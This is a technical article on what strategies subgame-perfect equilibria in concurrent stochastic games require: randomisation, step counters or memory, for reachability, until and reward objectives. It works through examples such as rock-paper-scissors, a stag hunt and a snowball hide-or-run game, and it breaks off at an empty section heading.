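# What strategies subgame-perfect equilibria need in stochastic games: randomisation and memory for reachability, until and reward objectives

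## Games, strategies and subgame-perfect equilibria

A stochastic game models several players who act step by step in a system that also changes by chance. The system is always in one of finitely many states. In each state, the players choose actions that together determine the probabilities of the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. According to Farina (2024), *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, it is especially popular in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learning programs share one environment. Computer scientists also use it in formal verification, which means proving that a system such as a pair of robots or a network protocol meets its requirements.

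An equilibrium of such a game is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, this holds from every point the game could reach, including points that the strategies would never lead to. Reinhard Selten introduced this stronger notion in 1965.

In some games, a strategy that fixes one action per state is enough. In others, a player has to randomise, count steps, or remember who broke an agreement many moves earlier. The difference matters in practice because strategies have to run on machines with limited memory. It also matters for algorithms because a search restricted to simple strategies misses every equilibrium that needs a more complex one.

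If every player discounts the future, so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1, then every finite game has an equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state. A. M. Fink and M. Takahashi proved this in 1964, and Farina gives a short proof from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. But a player who wants to reach a target, or to collect as much as possible before a deadline, does not discount, and without discounting the strategies an equilibrium needs depend on the kind of objective.

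### The model

Two movers are at a heavy table. At each step, each mover either lifts or rests without knowing what the other will do. If both lift, the table reaches the van with probability 0.9 and breaks with probability 0.1. If only one lifts, the table breaks with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays on the floor. If both rest, nothing happens. Once the table is in the van or broken, it stays that way.

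This is a concurrent stochastic game with two players and three states (floor, van, broken). *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) defines such a game as having a finite set of players, a finite set $S$ of states, a set $A_i(s)$ of actions that player $i$ may take in state $s$, and a transition function $\delta$. When the players jointly take the actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $\delta(s,a)(s')$. In this example, $\delta(\text{floor}, (\text{lift}, \text{rest}))(\text{broken}) = 0.3$. A player with nothing to decide in a state takes a dummy "idle" action.

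A reward structure assigns a number $r_S(s)$ to being in state $s$ and a number $r_A(s,a)$ to playing the joint action $a$ in $s$. Each player can have a separate structure, and the numbers may be negative. For example, a mover with a bad back might have a reward of −1 for every lift.

In a concurrent game, the players choose their actions at the same time. If only one player has a choice in each state, the game is turn-based, as chess is. If that player is the same in every state, the game is a Markov decision process, with one decision maker and chance. Turn-based games are a special case of concurrent games, so a theorem about all concurrent games also holds for them, and a turn-based counterexample refutes a claim about all concurrent games.

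### Strategies and what they cost to store

A history is the finite sequence of states visited so far and the actions taken between them. A strategy for player $i$ assigns to every history a probability distribution over the actions available in its last state. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player.

Strategies differ in two separate ways. One is whether they involve chance. A deterministic strategy picks one action for certain after each history, while a randomised strategy may, say, lift with probability 0.7. The other is how much of the history the choice depends on:

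- A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state.
- A step-dependent strategy depends on the current state and on the number of steps taken, or equivalently, under a deadline, the number left.
- A finite-memory strategy runs on a machine with finitely many internal memory values. At each step the machine picks an action from the current state and memory value, and then updates the value.
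- A full-history strategy may depend on everything that has happened.

Names for types of strategy vary between fields. Farina calls memoryless strategies "stationary" and step-dependent ones "Markovian". In *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (2026), Alluwaym, Main and Schewe call deterministic strategies "pure" and pure memoryless strategies "positional".

Consider a game with 10 states, 3 actions per player in each state and a deadline of 20 steps. Storing a deterministic choice takes one action name. Storing a randomised choice takes two probabilities, since the three sum to 1.

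| Strategy | What one player stores | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | one choice per state | 10 choices |
| Finite-memory, two memory values | one choice per state and memory value, plus the update rule | 20 choices and the rule |
| Step-dependent | one choice per state and step | 200 choices |
| Full history | one choice per history | more than $10^{19}$ choices |

The last number assumes that any state can follow any other, and it counts only sequences of states from one fixed start. Including actions would make it larger.

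Randomising only doubles the entries here, so memory is the main source of complexity. Brice (2025) notes in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that a memoryless strategy is exactly a finite-memory strategy whose machine has a single memory value. With a deadline of $k$ steps, a step counter needs only $k$ values, so every step-dependent strategy is a finite-memory strategy. Without a deadline, the counter is unbounded, so no finite machine can store it.

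### Nash equilibrium and the empty threat

Write $\mathbb{E}_s^{\sigma}(X_i)$ for the value that player $i$ can expect when play starts in state $s$ and everyone follows the profile $\sigma$. Here $X_i$ is the player's objective, a number attached to each possible course of play. The profile $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium from $s$ if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i'$,

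$$\mathbb{E}_s^{\sigma}(X_i) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_s^{\sigma_{-i}[\sigma_i']}(X_i),$$

where $\sigma_{-i}[\sigma_i']$ is the profile in which player $i$ switches to $\sigma_i'$ and everybody else carries on as before.

This condition admits an equilibrium that it should exclude. In Brice's example, Adélaïde and then Barthélémy choose whether to sign a document. Both earn money, say 1 each, if both sign, and otherwise neither earns anything. If both plan to sign, each gets 1 and nobody can do better. Now suppose that Adélaïde plans not to sign, and that Barthélémy plans not to sign whatever she does. Each gets 0. If Adélaïde alone switches to signing, Barthélémy still refuses, and if Barthélémy alone switches, Adélaïde's signature is still missing. Neither gains by deviating alone, so these plans also form a Nash equilibrium.

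This equilibrium is strange because Barthélémy plans to refuse if Adélaïde signs, even though he would then get 1 by signing and 0 by refusing. Game theorists call this a non-credible threat. The plans still form a Nash equilibrium because the Nash condition only compares payoffs from the start of the game, and under these plans Adélaïde never signs, so Barthélémy never has to carry out his threat.

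Subgame perfection fixes this problem by testing the profile after every history. The rest of the game after a history $h$ that ends in state $s$ is itself a game, called the subgame after $h$. It starts in $s$, each player continues with what their strategy prescribes after $h$, and the payoff of a continuation is the payoff of the whole play, including $h$. A profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, its remainder is a Nash equilibrium in the subgame. Brice and *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) both define it this way. Each history also induces a subgame in concurrent games (*Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, 2022). The definition covers histories that the profile itself would never produce and, as *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes them, those that only an irrational opponent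 would play. In the signing game, only the profile in which both players sign is subgame-perfect.

### "In every state" or "after every history"

The verification literature also uses "subgame-perfect" for a different condition. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call a profile subgame-perfect when it is a Nash equilibrium "in every state" of the game, which means the inequality above has to hold for every player and every starting state $s$. Their definition does not mention histories. Alluwaym and colleagues distinguish the two conditions and call a profile that meets this one an "everywhere" Nash equilibrium. A plain name for it is an equilibrium from every state.

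A memoryless profile that is an equilibrium from every state is often also subgame perfect. Suppose each player wants to reach a target, and some player could gain by deviating after a history that ends in $s$. The history cannot have visited that player's target already, because then there would be nothing left to gain. The player therefore faces the same task as at a fresh start in $s$, and the others, having no memory, behave as they would at a fresh start. So the player could also gain by the same deviation when starting from $s$, which contradicts the equilibrium from $s$. Alluwaym and colleagues use this argument for turn-based games without chance, but it also holds with chance. It extends to rewards that a player collects until reaching a target, since the reward already collected adds the same constant to the player's payoffs with and without the deviation.

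The argument fails once strategies have memory. Suppose Barthélémy signs if the game starts in the state where Adélaïde has already signed, but refuses if she signs during play, and Adélaïde refuses as before. No player can gain by deviating from any starting state, so this is an equilibrium from every state, even though it relies on the same empty threat. Deadlines cause a separate problem, because a player has fewer steps left after a history than at a fresh start. When rewards are added up over a fixed number of steps, even a memoryless profile can be an equilibrium from every state without being subgame-perfect, or the reverse.

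Conversely, a memoryless profile that is subgame-perfect from one state need not be an equilibrium from every state. Alluwaym and colleagues give a two-player example in which play starts at player 2's target. Player 2 has already won there and so loses nothing by playing badly afterwards, but playing the same way from another state can make player 2 miss the target.

The algorithm of Kwiatkowska and colleagues gives a stronger result than their definition requires. For games with a deadline, it works backwards from the last step and finds an equilibrium for every state and every number of remaining steps, so the result is also an equilibrium after every history. The looser definition still affects what strategies an equilibrium *needs*, because it admits more profiles, and some of those may be simpler.

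It is sometimes necessary to relax the definition further, to an ε-equilibrium, which is a profile where no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium if this holds after every history. Alluwaym and colleagues note that concurrent games in which players want to reach targets need not have an exact Nash equilibrium, though they do have memoryless ε-equilibria for every ε above 0. In 2020, Kwiatkowska and colleagues described the existence of exact equilibria for objectives without a deadline as an open problem, and they use ε-equilibria for these objectives, in their "every state" sense.

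### What the players want

Let $s_0 \alpha_0 s_1 \alpha_1 \dots$ be a course of play, where $s_j$ is the state and $\alpha_j$ is the joint action at step $j$. Let $T$ be a set of target states and $L$ a set of allowed states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues treat the following objectives, each of which assigns a number to every course of play.

| Objective | Notation | Value of the play |
|---|---|---|
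| Reachability | $\mathrm{F}\,T$ | 1 if $s_j \in T$ for some $j$, otherwise 0 |
| Bounded reachability | $\mathrm{F}^{\le k}\,T$ | 1 if $s_j \in T$ for some $j \le k$, otherwise 0 |
| Until | $L\ \mathrm{U}\ T$ | 1 if $s_j \in T$ for some $j$ and $s_i \in L$ for all $i < j$, otherwise 0 |
| Bounded until | $L\ \mathrm{U}^{\le k}\ T$ | the same, with $j \le k$ |
| Reward at step $k$ | $\mathrm{I}^{=k}$ | $r_S(s_k)$ |
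| Reward over $k$ steps | $\mathrm{C}^{\le k}$ | $\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \big(r_A(s_j,\alpha_j) + r_S(s_j)\big)$ |
| Reward until a target | $\mathrm{F}\,T$, with rewards | $\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \big(r_A(s_j,\alpha_j) + r_S(s_j)\big)$, with $m$ the first step in $T$; $\infty$ if play never reaches $T$ |

Each player maximises the expected value of the objective. For objectives that take only the values 0 and 1, this is the probability of success. Reachability is the until objective in which every state is allowed. In the movers example, "get the table into the van within two steps" is bounded reachability with $k = 2$, and "get it there without ever breaking it" is an until objective with $L = \{\text{floor}\}$ and $T = \{\text{van}\}$.

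The infinite value in the last row seems odd for a player who maximises, because never arriving would then be the best result. It suits costs better, because a robot that never reaches its goal takes infinitely long. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also handle players who minimise costs, by negating every number and solving the maximising version.

With objectives that have no deadline, play can also go on forever with nothing decided. If two movers always rest, for example, the table never leaves the floor. In a stopping game, whatever the players do, the probability is 1 that play reaches a point after which no player's result can change. Kwiatkowska and colleagues impose a version of this condition that depends on the objective. For an until objective, play must reach a state in $T$ or outside $L$ with probability 1, from every state and under every profile. For a reward that accumulates until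 a target, play must reach $T$ itself. Standard graph algorithms can check both conditions.

Plain reachability allows every state, so the stopping condition, taken literally, would require play to reach the target with probability 1, leaving the players nothing to compete over. A game with dead ends should therefore state its goal as an until objective and leave the dead ends out of $L$, as the mover example does with the broken table. The movers' game is still not a stopping game, because the movers can rest forever. It becomes one if a landlord locks the building with probability 0.05 at every step and the locked building is also a state outside $L$. The probability that the outcome is still undecided after 100 steps is then at most $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 percent, and it tends to 0 as play continues.

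### Finding the strategies

Most of the strategies in this literature come out of one procedure, backward induction. Suppose the values with $n-1$ steps left are already known for every state. To get the values with $n$ steps left, take each state $s$ in turn and build a game that lasts a single round. Its actions are those available in $s$, and if the players choose $a$, player $i$ receives

$$z_i(a) \;=\; r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s,a)(s') \cdot v_i^{n-1}(s'),$$

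where $v_i^{n-1}(s')$ is player $i$'s value in $s'$ with $n-1$ steps left, and $r_i(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, or 0 if the objective is a probability. Find an equilibrium of this single-round game, record the players' choices, and use the resulting payoffs as the values with $n$ steps left. States where a player's result can no longer change need no such game for that player.

The equilibrium chosen late in a game can change the payoffs earlier on. In the example of the movers without the landlord, both movers want the table in the van before the deadline. When the table is on the floor with one step left, each gets 0.9 if both lift and 0 otherwise. Lifting together is an equilibrium, and so is resting together, since a mover who lifts alone in the last step achieves nothing. Kwiatkowska and colleagues choose the social-welfare-optimal equilibrium, which has the largest sum of payoffs.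 Here that is lifting together, so the floor state is worth 0.9 to each mover with one step left. With two steps left, lifting together again gives 0.9, and so does resting together, because the movers can still lift in the next step. Lifting alone gives $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, since the table may break. Lifting together and resting together tie, and the procedure keeps one of them. If it had kept resting together for the last step, the floor state would have been worth 0 at that step, and resting together with two steps left would also have been worth 0.

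If one side's gain in a single round is exactly the other side's loss, a linear program finds the round's value and an optimal choice for each side. Otherwise, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute all the equilibria of the round and choose one with the highest total payoff. This can be slow because a round may have exponentially many equilibria. They group the players into two coalitions so that the problem has only two sides.

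With a deadline, the procedure stores a choice for every state and step. Without one, the standard method is value iteration, which runs the same calculation for more and more steps until the values barely change, then keeps only the choices from the final round. When the players' goals differ, value iteration can fail to converge if the game is not a stopping game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that even when it does converge, near agreement between two successive rounds does not guarantee that the values are close to the true ones.

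Version 3.0 of the program PRISM-games takes a description of a stochastic game and a property to check, and returns the values and strategies that achieve them. In general, these strategies are randomised. When the two sides have different goals, the strategies also use one extra bit of memory to record that one side's result can no longer change.

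## Rock-paper-scissors: why simultaneous moves call for randomised strategies

Two people play rock-paper-scissors and replay every draw. Player 1 wants to win a round before player 2 does, and player 2 wants to prevent that. Kwiatkowska and colleagues model this as a concurrent game with four states. In the first state, both players pick an action. The other three states represent a win for player 1, a win for player 2 and a draw, and play returns from each of them to the first. The transitions are deterministic, so any randomness has to come from the players.

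Player 1 has an until objective $L\ \mathrm{U}\ T$. The target set $T$ contains only the state in which player 1 has won, and $L$ contains the choosing state and the draw state. If the players draw forever, player 1 fails. The game is zero-sum.

### What a strategy can guarantee

In a zero-sum game, it makes sense to judge a strategy by its guarantee, which is the result it achieves against the opponent's best reply. The value of the game is the highest guarantee player 1 can get.

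Suppose player 1 uses a deterministic strategy. Even if it depends on the history, it fixes one action for the first round, say rock. Player 2 can then win by starting with paper. So every deterministic strategy, with or without memory, guarantees only 0.

Player 1 cannot play deterministically in any equilibrium, even though player 2 doesn't know player 1's plan. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. If player 1 played deterministically, player 2's best reply would win at once, and player 1 would then gain by switching to any strategy with a positive guarantee.

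Playing rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each does have a positive guarantee. Whatever player 2 does, player 1 wins the round with probability 1/3, loses it with probability 1/3, and otherwise faces the same situation again. The probability $v$ of winning first therefore satisfies

$$v = \tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \tfrac12.$$

Not every mixture works. If player 1 plays rock or paper with probability 1/2 each, player 2 can always play paper and never lose a round, so player 1's guaranteed probability of winning is still 0. If player 1 plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, paper is again the best reply. Player 1 then wins a round with probability 1/4 and loses it with probability 1/2, and so wins the whole game with probability 1/3.

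Memory cannot raise player 1's guarantee above 1/2, because player 2 can also play each move with probability 1/3. Each round is then equally likely to be a win, a loss or a draw, whatever player 1 does or remembers, so the value of the game is exactly 1/2.

Playing each move with probability 1/3 is the only optimal choice. Suppose player 1 opens with probabilities $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for rock, paper and scissors. If player 2 plays rock, player 1 wins with probability $x_2$ and replays with probability $x_1$, and a replay is worth at most 1/2. To guarantee 1/2, player 1 therefore needs $x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1 \ge \tfrac12$, which simplifies to $x_2 \ge x_3$ because the three probabilities sum to 1. The same calculation for paper and scissors gives $x_3 \ge x_1$ and $x_1 \ge x_2$, so all three are equal. This also applies after any run of draws, because if player 1 guaranteed less than 1/2 after some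 run, player 2 could steer towards it.

### The linear program

A single round of a zero-sum game is a matrix game. Player 1 picks a row $i$, player 2 picks a column $j$, and player 1 receives $z_{ij}$ from player 2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a value, which player 1 can guarantee and which player 2 can stop player 1 from exceeding, as long as both may randomise. With $l$ rows and $m$ columns, a linear program finds it:

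$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{l} x_i z_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,m, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{l} x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0.$$

Each inequality covers one column and requires the mixture $x$ to earn at least $v$ if player 2 plays that column. Checking single columns is enough, because the payoff against a mixture of columns is an average of the payoffs against each. The program solves for the probabilities $x_i$ as well as $v$, so its solution gives both the value and a strategy that guarantees it. The dual program, which minimises $v$ over player 2's probabilities, gives player 2's optimal strategy.

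For one round of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs 1, 0 and −1, the inequalities are $x_2 - x_3 \ge v$, $x_3 - x_1 \ge v$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge v$. Adding them gives $0 \ge 3v$, so $v$ is at most 0, and it equals 0 only if all three probabilities are 1/3.

In the repeated game, a draw is worth $w$, the value of playing on, while a win is worth 1 and a loss 0:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} w & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & w & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & w \end{pmatrix}$$

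Adding the three inequalities now gives $1 + w \ge 3v$, and player 1 achieves the maximum, $v = (1+w)/3$, by playing each move with probability 1/3. Value iteration starts from $w = 0$ and computes 1/3 for one round, then 4/9, 13/27 and 40/81 for two, three and four rounds, approaching 1/2. A limit on the number of rounds would lower player 1's value, but neither player would need to count rounds, because the optimal mixture is the same in every round.

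### From optimal play to equilibrium

Suppose both players use optimal strategies in a zero-sum game with value $v$. Player 1's strategy guarantees player 1 an expected payoff of at least $v$, and player 2's strategy holds that payoff to at most $v$, so it is exactly $v$. Neither player can gain by deviating, because the opponent's strategy still enforces its bound. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

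Conversely, if a Nash equilibrium gives player 1 the payoff $u$, player 2 cannot lower that payoff by switching strategy, so player 1's strategy guarantees $u$. Player 1 cannot raise it by switching either, so player 2's strategy limits it to $u$. Hence $u = v$, and all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) notes the same match between equilibria and optimal strategies in games where the modeller knows the transition probabilities only to within some range.

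Subgame perfection requires both strategies to be optimal after every history, not only at the start. Suppose player 2 can also forfeit a round, after which player 1 either takes the win or tosses a fair coin for it. If player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each and would toss the coin after a forfeit, player 1 still wins with probability at least 1/2, since forfeiting gains player 2 nothing. This strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with player 2 also playing each of the three moves with probability 1/3. The equilibrium isn't subgame-perfect, because after a forfeit player 1 does better by taking the win.

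A player can often repair such a strategy. *Sub-game optimal strategies in concurrent games with prefix-independent objectives* (2023) shows that, for objectives that no finite opening of the play can affect, a player who has an optimal strategy with only finitely many different mixtures also has one with finitely many mixtures that is optimal after every history. Reachability is such an objective if play stays in the target once it arrives. The original rock-paper-scissors game needs no repair, because playing each move with probability one third is optimal whenever the contest is still open. Both players playing this way is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and neither needs any memory.

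### If the players take turns

Whichever player sees the other's choice before replying wins immediately, so neither has a reason to randomise.

The same is true of zero-sum turn-based games in general. If only player 1 has a choice in a state, the matrix game there has a single column, and a mixture of rows earns a weighted average of the entries. This average can't exceed the largest entry, so some single action does at least as well as any mixture. In player 2's states the matrix has a single row, and player 2 picks the smallest entry.

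This argument works directly when there is a deadline. Without one, a player also has to avoid stalling. Suppose a player can step into the target or wait, and waiting leaves the option open. Both actions preserve a value of 1, yet a player who always waits never arrives. In finite turn-based games, a player who wants to reach a target always has an optimal strategy that avoids this problem and is deterministic and memoryless, meaning it fixes one action per state. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) cite this as a known result in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*. *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008) gives the same result for the opponent, who wants to keep play away from the target. Earlier work had also established the result for parity objectives, which depend on what happens infinitely often, and *A Direct Reduction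 from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) relies on it. Turning every state outside $L$ and $T$ into a dead end reduces an until objective to reachability. Since both players' strategies are memoryless and optimal from every state, they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

With simultaneous moves, players may need to randomise, and the player who wants to reach the target may have no optimal strategy, only strategies that come arbitrarily close to the value. Kiefer and colleagues prove that if an optimal strategy exists, a memoryless randomised one is enough.

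Not all simultaneous moves are like rock-paper-scissors, though. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, look at the table of outcomes that the players' actions produce in a state. They call the table determined if, however one labels its outcomes as wins for player 1 or player 2, either some row contains only wins for player 1 or some column contains only wins for player 2. Compare these two tables:

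$$\begin{pmatrix} x & x \\ y & z \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} x & y \\ y & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The left table is determined. If $x$ is a win for player 1, player 1 wins by choosing the top row. If not, player 1 wins with the bottom row when $y$ and $z$ are both wins for player 1, and otherwise player 2 has a winning column. The right table is matching pennies. If $x$ is a win for player 1 and $y$ isn't, no row guarantees a win for player 1 and no column guarantees one for player 2, so the table is not determined. Rock-paper-scissors is not determined for the same reason. If every state of a zero-sum game has a determined table, both players have deterministic optimal strategies, just as in a turn-based game, and for reachability these can be memoryless. Conversely, any table that isn't determined can produce a game with no deterministic optimal strategy, even if the players have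 no real choice anywhere else in the game.

Hiding a choice can raise a player's expected profit. In *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues model a stock market in which two investors decide each month whether to invest, while the market may bar them. Investors who cash in during the same month earn less. Over three months, with everyone else playing against the first investor, the best turn-based strategy is to invest in the first month, for an expected profit of 3.75. If everyone moves at once, the first investor can expect about 4.33 by investing in the first month with probability about 0.495 and, in some cases, randomising again in the second. The profit is higher because the second investor can no longer be sure of investing in the same month. With only one investor against the market, simultaneous moves make no difference, because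 the market can work out when investing is optimal without seeing the decision.

### When the players' goals are not opposed

When the players' interests partly agree, a single value no longer describes the game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating together gives a high payoff but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Player 1 faces a coalition of two players, of whom neither, one or both may cooperate. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then the coalition's.

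| | Coalition stays out | Half of it cooperates | Coalition cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

This game has three Nash equilibria:

- Everyone stays out, with payoffs (2, 4).
- Everyone cooperates, with payoffs (6, 9).
- Player 1 stays out with probability 5/9 and cooperates with probability 4/9, while the coalition stays out with probability 2/3 and fully cooperates with probability 1/3. The payoffs are again (2, 4).

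In the randomised equilibrium, each side's probabilities make the other side indifferent between cooperating and staying out. Cooperating earns player 1 $\tfrac13 \cdot 6 = 2$, and full cooperation earns the coalition $\tfrac49 \cdot 9 = 4$. Sending one member would earn the coalition only $\tfrac59 \cdot 2 + \tfrac49 \cdot 6 \approx 3.8$. So nobody can gain by deviating, but randomising earns both sides no more than staying out would.

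In a zero-sum game, each player can choose an optimal strategy independently, because any two optimal strategies form an equilibrium. In this game, the players need to choose strategies from the same equilibrium. If player 1 cooperates, expecting (6, 9), and the coalition stays out, expecting (2, 4), player 1 gets 0. An algorithm that synthesises strategies for both sides therefore needs a rule for selecting one equilibrium, as it did for the two movers.

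In the stag hunt, the welfare rule selects (6, 9), with a sum of 15 against 6 for the others. For costs, the corresponding rule minimises the sum, so if the numbers in the table were costs, it would select (2, 0), where player 1 stays out and the coalition cooperates. The largest sum is unique, but the players may split it differently in different equilibria. For example, equilibria with payoffs (1, 3) and (3, 1) tie. The value iteration of Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore checks the sum for convergence and not the individual payoffs.

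The welfare rule can also leave some players much worse off than others. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes three cars at an intersection, each of which can proceed or yield. The welfare rule makes the second car yield while the other two proceed, with payoffs (5, −5, 5). A fairness rule that minimises the gap between payoffs selects a randomised equilibrium, in which the first car always yields and the other two yield with probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.99. The payoffs are nearly equal, at about −9.3, −9.9 and −9.3, but every car is worse off than under the welfare rule. The paper's alternative is a correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a shared random signal. If a fair coin determines whether the second car or the other two proceed, each car's expected payoff is 0.

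### How programs find the equilibria

For two players, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use labelled polytopes. Each action of either player has its own label. A player's mixture has the labels of that player's own actions that it never uses and of the opponent's actions that are best replies to it. A pair of mixtures is an equilibrium exactly when the two together have every label, because then every action is either unused or a best reply.

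In the stag hunt, labels 1 and 2 stand for player 1 staying out and cooperating, respectively, and labels 3, 4 and 5 stand for the coalition's three actions in the order of the table. If player 1 cooperates, action 1 is unused and the coalition's best reply is 5, so the labels are 1 and 5. If the coalition fully cooperates, actions 3 and 4 are unused and player 1's best reply is 2, so the labels are 2, 3 and 4. Together these strategies have all five labels, so they form an equilibrium. If player 1 cooperates while the coalition stays out, the labels are only 1, 4 and 5, so this is not an equilibrium. The program passes these conditions to a constraint solver, collects all the solutions and then applies the welfare rule.

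With three or more players, a player's expected payoff depends on products of several opponents' probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses support enumeration instead. A support is the set of actions that a player uses with positive probability. For each combination of supports, the program looks for probabilities under which all of a player's used actions earn the same expected payoff and no unused action earns more. Among these solutions, it looks for the one with the largest total payoff.

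In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects rather than cooperates gets 9 instead of 7 if both others cooperate, 5 instead of 3 if one does, and 1 instead of 0 if neither does. Defecting always earns more, so cooperating can't be in the support of an equilibrium strategy. The only remaining combination of supports has all three players defecting, and each gets 1.

If player $i$ has $|A_i|$ actions, there are $\prod_i (2^{|A_i|}-1)$ combinations of supports. The stag hunt has 21, but a game with three players and four actions each has 3,375. In the 2022 experiments, finding the best Nash equilibrium of one randomly generated game of that size took about ten minutes, while a linear program found the best correlated equilibrium in under a tenth of a second.

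### Required or merely possible

A game requires randomisation if all its equilibria use it. This is true of rock-paper-scissors and of any game in which players reach a round that has no deterministic equilibrium whatever happens later. The stag hunt has both randomised and deterministic equilibria, and the welfare rule chooses a deterministic one. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that synthesised strategies need randomisation, they mean that an algorithm has to allow for it in every state, even though some states may not use it. For example, once one side's result is settled, the other side faces an ordinary decision problem and can play deterministically.

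The selection rule can also make randomisation necessary when the equilibrium condition doesn't. Suppose two players can each stay at home or go out and show heads or tails. If both stay at home, each gets 1. If only one goes out, both get 0. If both go out, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 2 when the coins match, and player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 4 when they differ. Staying at home is a deterministic equilibrium with a sum of 2. Going out and choosing heads or tails with probability 1/2 each is an equilibrium that gives each player 3. No deterministic equilibrium has both players going out, since one of them would always gain by showing the other side of the coin. The welfare-optimal equilibrium therefore requires randomisation, even though a deterministic equilibrium exists.

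In turn-based games, players don't need to randomise when there are two sides with opposite goals. They also don't need to when there is a deadline, whatever their goals, because they can use backward induction to find one best action for the player who moves in each state and step. Without a deadline, a turn-based game between several players with different goals can require randomisation, even if the game itself involves no chance.

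## Hide or run: reaching a target with and without a deadline

A runner is hiding behind a bush and wants to get home dry. A thrower has one snowball and wants to hit the runner, or at least keep them behind the bush. In each round, the runner hides or runs, and at the same moment the thrower throws or waits:

- If the runner runs and the thrower waits, the runner gets home and wins.
- If the runner runs and the thrower throws, the snowball hits and the runner loses.
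- If the runner hides and the thrower throws, there is no snowball left, so the runner walks home and wins.
- If the runner hides and the thrower waits, they play another round.

P. R. Kumar and T. H. Shiau described this game in 1981, according to *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010). It has three states: the bush, home, and hit. The outcome is undecided only at the bush. The runner has an until objective with $L = \{\text{bush}\}$ and $T = \{\text{home}\}$, and the thrower wants the opposite, so the game is zero-sum.

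### With a deadline

Suppose the runner has to get home within $n$ rounds and loses if the rounds run out. This is the bounded until objective $L\ \mathrm{U}^{\le n}\ T$, and backward induction solves it. Let $v(n)$ be the runner's value with $n$ rounds left, so that $v(0) = 0$. Hiding while the thrower waits leaves the runner with $n-1$ rounds, so the runner's winning probabilities are:

| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
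|---|---|---|
| Runner runs | 0 | 1 |
| Runner hides | 1 | $v(n-1)$ |

If the runner runs with probability $p$, they win with probability $1-p$ against a throw and $p + (1-p)\,v(n-1)$ against a wait. Raising $p$ helps against a wait and hurts against a throw, so the guarantee is highest when the two are equal:

$$1-p = p + (1-p)\,v(n-1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1-v(n-1)}{2-v(n-1)}, \qquad v(n) = 1-p = \frac{1}{2-v(n-1)}.$$

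Starting from $v(0)=0$, the values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. In general

$$v(n) = \frac{1}{2-\frac{n-1}{n}} = \frac{n}{n+1},$$

and the runner runs with probability $1/(n+1)$. The table is symmetric, so the same calculation shows that the thrower throws with probability $1/(n+1)$. With nine rounds left, each player acts with probability 1/10. In the last round, each tosses a fair coin.

These are the only optimal strategies. If the runner chose any other $p$ with $n$ rounds left, one of the thrower's two replies would hold the runner below $v(n)$. If the runner's guarantee in the later rounds were below $v(n-1)$, the thrower could also hold the runner below $v(n)$ by waiting now. The same argument applies to the thrower. Since every equilibrium of a zero-sum game consists of optimal strategies, both players must change their probabilities at every step in any Nash equilibrium, not only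 in a subgame-perfect one. The contest is still open only if the runner has hidden and the thrower has waited in every round so far, so a player needs to know only the number of rounds left.

There is another way to see why the probabilities must rise. Imagine that the runner decides in advance in which round to run, or never to run. The probability of hiding in the first $j-1$ rounds is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}\cdots\frac{n-j+2}{n-j+3} = \frac{n-j+2}{n+1},$$

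and the runner then runs in round $j$ with probability $1/(n-j+2)$. The product is $1/(n+1)$ for every $j$, so the optimal runner picks one of $n+1$ plans with equal probability. The thrower also has $n+1$ plans: throw in round 1, 2, …, $n$, or never. The runner loses exactly when both pick the same plan, because then either they run into the snowball or time runs out with nothing having happened. The whole game is therefore a guessing game with $n+1$ options, in which the thrower guesses correctly with probability $1/(n+1)$. To spread the plans evenly, a player who has not yet acted must become more and more likely to act.

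### What a player without a counter loses

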